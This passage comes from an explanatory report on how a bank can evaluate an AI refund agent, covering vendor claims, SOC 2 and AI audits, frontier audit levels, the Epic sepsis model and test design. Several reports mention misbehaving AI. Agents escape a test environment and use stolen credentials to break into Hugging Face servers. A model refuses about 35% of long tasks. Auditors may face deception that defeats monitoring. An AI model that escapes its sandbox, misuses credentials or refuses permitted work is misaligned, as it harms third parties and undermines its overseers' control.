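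The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that states require a vendor fact sheet before they award or renew a contract. It reports an analysis of thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, in which only 5.3% of provisions dealt with transparency. A requirement would deal with the blank boxes and broken links in the GovAI sheets. It would do less about the 18 sheets that named a metric without a number, since those vendors had filled in the box. GovAI vendors already had to submit a sheet to join the coalition. A compulsory form would work better if it had separate fields for the number of test cases, the version tested and the result.

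### Turning a vague claim into one a buyer can check

One vendor in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the software company made the same claim about the refund agent, at least five pieces of information would be missing.

| Missing detail | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| Cases | Fifty easy questions written by the vendor's staff are a poor guide to what customers will send. The bank needs to know how many cases there were, where they came from and whether the vendor had used them to adjust the agent. |
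| Metric | A "response" may be accurate when the text is correct, even if the agent then pays the wrong claim. The bank needs to know what counted as correct and who decided. |
| Version | The vendor may have tested an older agent, or the same agent on a different model. |
| Baseline | If 90% of the test requests were valid, a program that approved every request would also score 90%. |
| Uncertainty | If the agent got 45 of 50 cases right, its true accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. |

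A claim that the bank could check might read as follows. All the figures are invented.

> In November 2026 we tested version 4.2 of the refund agent. The appendix lists the model version and instructions. We drew 1,000 refund requests at random from those that three banks received in September. We had not used any of them to build or adjust the agent. Two experienced refund clerks separately decided each request under the bank's written policy, and a third settled disagreements. The agent matched the clerks' decision in 900 cases (90%, 95% confidence interval 88% to 92%). It refused 40 of the 700 valid requests and paid 60 of the 300 invalid ones. Version 4.1 decided 870 of the same requests correctly, and approving every request would have given the correct decision in 700 cases. We will give the bank all the cases, with customers' details removed, and the agent's decision on each.

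The confidence interval is the range of accuracy rates reasonably consistent with the result, allowing for chance in which requests the vendor sampled. It does not account for other differences, such as a bank's customers sending more complicated requests than those in the sample.

The bank can now recount the results, ask its own clerks to decide a sample of the cases, and run the same requests through the agent the vendor is offering. It can also see what kind of mistakes the agent makes. This agent paid one in five invalid requests, and at $200 each those 60 payments would cost $12,000. Another agent could also score 90% by refusing 100 valid requests and paying no invalid ones. It would lose the bank no money to false refunds, but it would wrongly turn away more than twice as many honest customers.

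The bank cannot easily verify one part of the claim, that the vendor had never used these requests to adjust the agent. It can ask the vendor to repeat the statement in the contract, and it can test the agent on requests the vendor has never seen. It would want its own test anyway. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in a law article on evaluating AI, warn that internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about how a system performs in real use. The claim also covers only ordinary requests, so the vendor would have to report resistance to prompt injection separately.

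### What documents can show and tests cannot

The bank can't answer some of its most important questions by sending the agent test messages. These include how long the vendor keeps the messages, in which country, who can read them, and whether anyone will use them to train a model. The bank has to get the answers from the vendor in writing. A written answer is unverified until an auditor checks it, but it commits the vendor to a position and gives the bank grounds for complaint if the answer proves false.

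A vendor's data terms can prevent a test from taking place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Claude Fable 5 because it did not want its private test questions to be subject to Anthropic's data-retention requirement. The bank has the same problem with real customers' messages, so it should read the retention terms before it uploads a year of refund requests for testing. Terms may also differ between accounts. The vendor that scored 3 for training data in the GovAI study trained on text from individual free accounts, which matters if a bank's staff try the free version first.

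Subcontractors are equally hard to find by testing. A customer sees the same chat window whether the software company runs everything itself or sends each message through four other firms. The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue includes a control on what Bregkou calls a service bill of materials, in effect a parts list for the product. The bank could learn from this list that a translation company it has never heard of receives its customers' messages.

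Documents and logs can also show which model produced an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks it was given. The service switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the response. A tester who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with some of the older model's work. The bank should ask whether its agent can switch models this way and where the switch would be recorded.

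A developer may even limit a model deliberately. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) points to a passage in the June system card where Anthropic disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. A tester who got a weak answer to such a request could not easily tell a deliberate limit from a lack of ability. This limit would not affect refunds, but the bank would learn of a similar one that did only if the vendor disclosed it. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic listed corrections to it, including figures that named the wrong model, and noted that an earlier version had described the initial form of these safeguards. A bank that relies on such a document should keep a dated copy and check for later versions before it signs a contract.

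## Certificates, audits and independent evaluators

An outside assessor can check some of what a vendor says about itself, and software companies often send buyers the results, usually as a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate or a badge from one of the newer AI schemes. Most of these checks concern how the company runs its business. They may provide little evidence of how the refund agent treats customers, so the bank needs to find out what the assessor examined.

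### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 is an examination of a service company's controls, the procedures it uses to run and protect its systems. Accountants carry it out under standards from the AICPA, the American accounting profession's main body. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on the cybersecurity of health benefit plans, a report includes the company's description of its system, its written assertion that its controls meet the criteria, and the auditor's opinion on both. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but a report need not cover all five.

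A Type 1 report covers only whether the company designed its controls suitably. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a stated period, and it includes the auditor's tests and results. According to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*, auditors question staff, watch them work, inspect records and repeat procedures, and they use the same methods for companies that sell AI.

Suppose the software company requires a manager to approve every change to the refund agent's instructions. The auditor picks 25 of the year's changes and finds an approval for each. This is good evidence that the company follows its rules. But the manager may have approved instructions that lead the agent to pay one in five invalid requests, and the auditor could complete this test without sending the agent a message. The accounting firm Sensiba writes in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports focus on IT controls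 and do not validate an AI system's accuracy. This description is fair, although Sensiba sells an alternative in which accountants carry out procedures agreed in advance. That alternative could help the bank if the procedures included running several hundred refund requests through the agent.

The bank should also check which companies the report covers. A vendor that relies on another supplier can include that supplier's controls in the examination or "carve out" the supplier, which excludes them. If the software company carves out the model developer, the bank needs a separate report from the developer. The bank should check the report's dates too, because a report on the year to September 2026 covers only one month of an agent that the company launched that September.

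The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG, which carries out SOC examinations, expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Until then, a SOC 2 report remains useful for questions such as who can read customers' messages.

### When the auditor's work is in doubt

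A SOC 2 report is only as reliable as the auditor's work. In March 2026, anonymous accusers alleged that Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations, had fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the accusers examined 494 SOC 2 reports and found 493 of them nearly identical. Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company said that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

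Some similarity is normal, because auditors use standard wording and many small software companies have similar controls. Identical test results would be much harder to explain. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It says it will act against members who broke professional standards, had no licence or had not enrolled in peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work.

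Before these allegations, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, warned in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* that speed might be reducing quality and objectivity. According to the journal's *AICPA Guides Peer Reviewers to Address SOC 2 Risks*, AICPA staff then planned to contact the leaders of peer reviews of SOC 2 firms early in the process, starting on June 1.

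A bank can make some of these checks itself in an afternoon. It can look up the auditor's licence, ask for the firm's latest peer review, and see whether the system description mentions a refund agent. If the description would fit any software company, the bank should ask the auditor what it tested.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the newer AI schemes

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO publishes the standard, while separate certification bodies audit companies and issue the certificates. An auditor might check that a company assesses the risks of its products, assigns someone to manage them and corrects the problems it finds.

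The standard sets no maximum error rate for a refund agent, so a company with a mediocre product could meet the standard if it had a sound process for managing the product's risks. The bank should ask for the certificate's scope, which may cover only part of the company, and for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and its reasons for leaving others out.

Newer schemes address AI more directly. At the second level of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, for example, an outside assessor checks the vendor's controls. But the assessor may confirm that the refund agent has an input filter without measuring how many attacks get past it.

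AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA launched an assurance that combines it with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations, which have an obvious interest in the claim, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

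AIUC also offers insurance for agents, according to a press release from Fieldguide (2026), an AI vendor that AIUC certified in May. An insurer has a reason to find weaknesses because it pays when an agent fails, but it also earns money from certificates and premiums, which gives it a reason to certify many customers. The incentive to find weaknesses is stronger if AIUC bears large losses itself, so the bank could ask how much insurance comes with the certificate and whether it covers refunds obtained through prompt injection. The bank should also ask for the results of any attacks the assessors tried on the agent, and which version they attacked.

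### Combining checks of process and behaviour

The bank needs both tests of the agent's behaviour and an audit of the vendor's management process, because it will use the agent through many updates. A test might show that version 4.2 refused 95 of 100 fraudulent requests, but not whether anyone will test version 4.3. An audit might show that the vendor tests every version before release, though those tests may still be poor.

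*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes audits, which examine a system's results, usually after launch, from assurance, which also covers how people produced those results and can begin during development. The researchers require an assurance method to examine both process and outcomes, cover every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, recommend improvements, and have evidence that it works in practice.

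The assessor starts with a table showing who is responsible for what, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it. The assessor then interviews leaders, developers, users and people whom the system affects, with different questions for each group. Finally, the assessor rates the process and the results against a rubric of good practice, called a maturity matrix, and writes a report from a template. At the bank, an assessor might learn from a refund clerk that the written policy omits a common kind of claim, then find that the developers' test cases omit it too.

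The researchers tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six outside experts. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. The research team applied the method itself in both trials, so the trials mainly show that its designers can use it. The experts judged how useful the method seemed but did not carry out an assessment. The researchers call for larger and longer studies and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results.

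The materials are public, so a bank could use the interview questions now. It would still need the software company to make its developers available, which is another term to settle before signing the contract.

### Four levels of assurance for model developers

The software company can give an assessor access to its own records, but access to the model's records has to come from the model developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

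| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
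| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of training and test logs, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware |
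| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Very little | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

The bank has less access than even AAL-1 requires, because it cannot turn off the model's safety filters or compare unreleased versions. Yet an AAL-1 audit supports only a modest conclusion, for example that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. That last check would be particularly useful to a buyer.

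Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if there was investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets.

They judged that the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. To show that a company has no secret training run, auditors must account for its computing power, which is difficult to do reliably. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has been running, and probably government involvement. Even AAL-3 requires years of continuous access and payment from someone other than the audited company, an arrangement the industry would first have to create. The team thought that, with prompt investment, AAL-3 might be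 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. An audit report would name the model version, the safety settings and the kinds of change that require a new review. This would be far more useful to the bank than a certificate with a fixed expiry date, because the developer may replace the model a week after the audit.

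### Government institutes and METR

Outside organizations already do some evaluation of large developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test developers' models, sometimes before release. They look for abilities that could threaten the public, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and try to defeat the models' safeguards. METR, an American nonprofit, studies how well models can carry out long tasks on their own and whether developers could keep such models under control.

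These evaluators can get access that a bank could not negotiate. The British institute and Anthropic have tried a setup that uses secure hardware to protect both sides' confidential material during a test, but Brundage and colleagues note that the two have used it only on small systems outside live service.

METR also investigates incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

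If the refund agent runs on an OpenAI model, that incident gives the bank a reason to limit the agent's credentials to those it needs. But the report cannot show whether the agent follows the bank's refund policy or whether the software company's filters work. A model that gives no useful help with building a weapon may still accept a forged receipt. The bank can reuse public findings about the model's general weaknesses, such as CAISI's model comparisons, if they cover the version it is buying.

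### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An evaluator with excellent access may still be reluctant to criticise a client. Brundage and colleagues write that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but they don't think this rule is enough, because the auditor may hope for more work. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, require a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and limit how much an auditor depends on any one client.

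Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI. The team very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. An evaluator with a $1 million client would need $10 million in annual fees to keep that client at 10%, and the industry has only a handful of leading developers. A higher limit may be necessary at first. Evaluators could also earn money from other clients, though selling advice to the companies they audit would create a new conflict of interest.

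Who controls an audit's scope can matter as much as who pays for it. Suppose the software company hires a respected evaluator but allows it to test only whether the agent uses offensive language. The evaluator could honestly report that it found no problems without ever having tried to obtain a false refund. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and pass marks, and to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. The report should list anything the auditor could not examine and explain why.

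Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts case by case, and some developers do not disclose who tested their models. A company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and keep an unfixed weakness out of public view. If it can also suppress the whole report, buyers will see mostly favourable reports. AEF-1, a standard recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose their identity, the scope of their work, the limits on their access, any restrictions on publication, and conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

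The bank can avoid some of these problems by hiring an evaluator itself, but a security firm that hopes to sell the bank more work has a reason to make its findings sound alarming. The bank should ask for a record of each successful attack so that its own staff can repeat the attack.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Independence also depends on whether a developer's employees can speak openly to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was public by early October 2026. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material may have reached an outside AI safety organisation.

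OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called the matter a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but Chan reports that it did not say more specifically what the three had done.

The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that what the company said about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety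 monitors into the company.

The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee with permission to talk to an evaluator may still disclose something the permission does not cover. A company can also apply a broad confidentiality rule selectively, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to rule that out. In either case, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, who rely on staff to tell them when documents and practice differ.

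Clearer rules would protect both sides. Brundage and colleagues call for written agreements on what auditors may see and how they may use it, quick mediation of disputes, and protected channels for whistleblowers. An agreement could also name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss without asking permission each time. The bank can include a smaller version in its own contract by allowing the software company's engineers to answer its testers' questions directly.

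### Should audits be compulsory?

One objection to compulsory audits is their cost. If the software company charges each bank $60,000 a year, a $300,000 audit would use up a year's fees from five customers. A large competitor could pay for the audit more easily, so requiring one of every vendor might leave buyers with fewer to choose from. The proposal from Brundage and colleagues concerns frontier developers, which can spread the cost over many more customers. They also suggest cheaper levels of audit where errors would do less harm, and expect automation to lower some costs.

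Critics also fear that companies may learn to satisfy the auditor's checklist without becoming safer, and that standards that take years to revise may be out of date. Brundage and colleagues share this concern, but they also warn that very flexible standards let companies shop for a lenient auditor. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed, letting the methods change, and creating a body to inspect the auditors. They point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

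The SOC 2 market gives some support to both sides. No general law requires these reports, but so many customers demand them that vendors have a strong incentive to get one quickly and cheaply. A legal requirement for AI audits could add to this pressure. However, the AICPA can investigate poor work through its professional standards and peer review, and AI evaluators have no equivalent with the same authority.

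The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Auditing a frontier developer requires knowledge of AI, computer security, corporate governance and sometimes biology. Many people with the right experience own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, training and teams drawn from several organisations, and they acknowledge that demanding more audits than the profession can perform encourages corner-cutting. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, and could gain from greater demand, though they also know better than most how few people can do the work.

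Phasing in the requirement seems more defensible than imposing it on every vendor at once. Governments could begin with the few developers whose models underlie thousands of products, and extend the rule as the number of competent auditors grows. The company that built the refund agent would probably be exempt for years, so the bank would still have to arrange its own tests.

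## Testing a product on the buyer's own cases

To run an acceptance test, the bank needs only black-box access to the agent, past refund requests and some staff time. It defines the task and the costly errors, samples real cases, decides the correct answers and sets pass marks. It then runs the agent as configured, compares it with the current process, and has it work alongside staff before letting it pay anyone. The history of a product that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why a buyer should run its own test even when the vendor has tested on far more cases.

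### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

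In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on their own hospital's records. The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

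Hospital Pharmacy Europe mistakenly described these figures as the percentage of sepsis cases that the model could identify, and a buyer could easily make the same mistake. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model identified only 33% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Clinicians who followed the alerts would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

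Epic had not necessarily made an error. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the hospital had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, while the hospital wanted to know when patients became ill. The model also counted antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although a doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that a random alert would have been about as good as the model at ruling sepsis out in two county emergency departments.

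Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. It beat the first version at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

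Even the better model needed local testing. The table gives the alert threshold score each health system would need to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
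| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases. The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

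### Defining costly errors and setting pass marks

For each request, the bank's agent should pay, refuse or refer the customer to staff, as the refund policy requires. An overall accuracy rate counts all errors equally, so the bank should set a separate limit for each kind. The limits below are invented for a test with 500 past requests, 350 of them valid, and 50 extra questions that the policy does not answer.

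| Error | Likely harm | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pays an invalid request | The bank loses up to $200 | At most 3 of 150 |
| Refuses a valid request | A customer loses money the bank owes | At most 7 of 350 |
| Invents an answer instead of referring the question to staff | The bank may have to honour a false promise | At most 2 of 50 |
| Reveals another customer's details | The bank cannot take the information back | None |

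An agent that paid ten invalid requests and refused no valid ones would decide 490 of 500 requests correctly but fail this test. The last limit is strict, but a test with no leaks would not prove that the agent never leaks.

The bank should write the limits down before anyone sees a result, because people who have spent months on a purchase can usually find a reason to excuse a near miss. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital team that set targets in advance for its own alert. The team wanted to catch 80% of cases with a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. The alert met the false-positive target but caught only 76% of cases. The team accepted the shortfall because an earlier tool had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped paying attention. Because the target was on record, others could see what the team had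 given up and judge whether it was worthwhile.

The bank must also decide what to count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations. Counting each hospitalization once, they got an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. Counting by hospitalization also ignores false alarms that sepsis patients triggered long before they became ill.

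For refunds, the bank should probably score each claim as a whole, since a customer gains little from five polite and accurate messages if the sixth wrongly refuses the money. It should still inspect the steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring both an agent's final result and its whole course of action, including unwanted side effects.

### Sampling real cases

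The bank can draw its 500 requests at random from recent months, including those that customers abandoned or staff passed to a manager, since a test that uses only completed files will be easier than the real work. A random sample will contain few people from small groups, such as customers who write in a less common language or relatives managing a dead customer's account. The bank can add 100 cases from each such group and score them separately, because mixing them into the main sample would distort the overall error rate.

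An audit of a public employment agency found differences between groups that did not show in the overall result. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses a platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. Its analysts choose the search terms, review the profiles the platform returns and draw up a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

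Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 9.45% of men. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, just under the 0.80 that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.76. Only 285 records belonged to people who gave their gender as non-binary or other, so a random sample of 500 would probably have included none.

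No one aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the data. Either way, the records could not show how the process treats them. A bank could make the same mistake by sampling only chat messages when many of its older customers call instead.

The audit required five years of operational data and a detailed account of seven stages, from receiving a vacancy to handing over the shortlist, but not TalentClue's code. The vendor gave neither the agency nor the auditor its matching rules or any results from its own fairness tests. The agency had not recorded the analysts' search terms or which candidates the platform left out. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure the gaps but not determine how much the candidates, the platform and the analysts each contributed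 to them. The bank can avoid part of this problem by recording every request, the policy in force and the reason for each decision for several months before the test.

Old cases can also mislead. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while both rates roughly halved. Results from the 2017 records would have been a poor guide to the 2022 process, which is a reason to prefer recent cases and to repeat the test later.

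### Settling the correct answers

The bank's staff may have decided some past requests wrongly, so experienced clerks can decide each sampled request again without seeing the original decision or the agent's. If the clerks still disagree after discussing a case, the policy may be unclear, and the bank could accept either answer or require the agent to refer the case to staff.

Errors in a test's answer key can make a good agent look bad. τ-bench, a public benchmark, simulates customer service conversations in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Researchers who checked its 50 airline tasks found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence in their answers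 also looked better justified, because the full set had marked some of their confident, correct answers as wrong. When the bank's agent fails a case, someone should check the answer key before blaming the agent. They should also check a sample of the cases it passed.

### Running the product as configured

The test copy has to match the live agent even in settings that seem minor. Hospitals often mute repeated sepsis alerts to spare their staff, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. If a hospital tested the model without muting and then turned muting on, its test results would not apply to the system in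 use.

Language models have comparable settings, including how much effort a model spends on an answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a "hallucination rate" of 11%, according to Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for the same model at medium effort. The bank should ask which effort setting its agent uses.

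### What a public score can tell the bank

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis calculates it as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The model still ranked second in Artificial Analysis' overall index, where avoiding guesses counts for only 5% of the score.

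A model can have a hallucination rate of 59% even if far fewer than 59% of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is the wrong answers' share of that combined 21%, or about 57%. A model that knew far less could have a much lower rate by declining whenever it was unsure. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

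These figures are a reason for the bank to test for guessing, and perhaps to ask the software company why it chose a particular model. The bank cannot use them to predict how often the refund agent will invent a policy, because the questions cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and test what a model remembers, whereas the agent should look up the bank's rules. The agent may also have instructions to refer doubtful questions to staff. The 50 unanswerable questions in the bank's own test measure how often the agent invents a policy.

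Public tests also change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cut the guessing rate from its predecessor's 92% to 51%. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October, removing some that had become too easy, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that OpenAI's models have started guessing more. τ³-Banking is closer to the bank's business because it tests agents on customer support for a financial company. It would help the bank draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't include the bank's own policy or customers.

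### Repeating each case

A language model can handle the same request differently each time, so one run per case is not enough. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Real runs are not independent, because some requests are harder than others. Each of the three invented agents below has an average success rate of 90%.

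| Agent | Succeeds on a single run | Succeeds on all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every request | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of requests and has a 50% chance on the rest | 90% | 80% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The bank might prefer the third agent even though it fails the same requests on every run. If all its failures involve foreign-currency payments, for example, the bank can send those requests to staff. It can't do this with the first agent, whose errors could occur on any request. Runs can fail together for reasons unrelated to the request, such as when the payment system is slow for an hour, so the bank should spread them over several days. Eight runs of 100 requests provide less evidence than one run of 800 different requests, and for the third agent, the seven extra runs of each request would add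 none.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) use the intraclass correlation to separate these two sources of variation. In their work, this statistic is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from the agent's inconsistency. Their estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Refund decisions probably resemble the structured tasks, though the bank could check this with a small trial.

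The bank can use the same statistic to choose between two configurations of the agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to measure the share of variation that reflects real differences between configurations rather than luck. If that share is r for single runs, the standard formula gives a share of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) for the average of n runs. With r at 0.5, four runs raise the share to 0.8. With r at 0.2, reaching 0.8 takes 16 runs, so a bank that ran each configuration once could easily choose the worse one.

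Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve reliability measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. They studied everyday variation and did not test deliberate attacks.

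| Property | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, steps and costs stayed the same across runs | Results varied considerably for every model |
| Robustness | Whether the agent coped with faults, new formats and rewording | Most coped well with faults and formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
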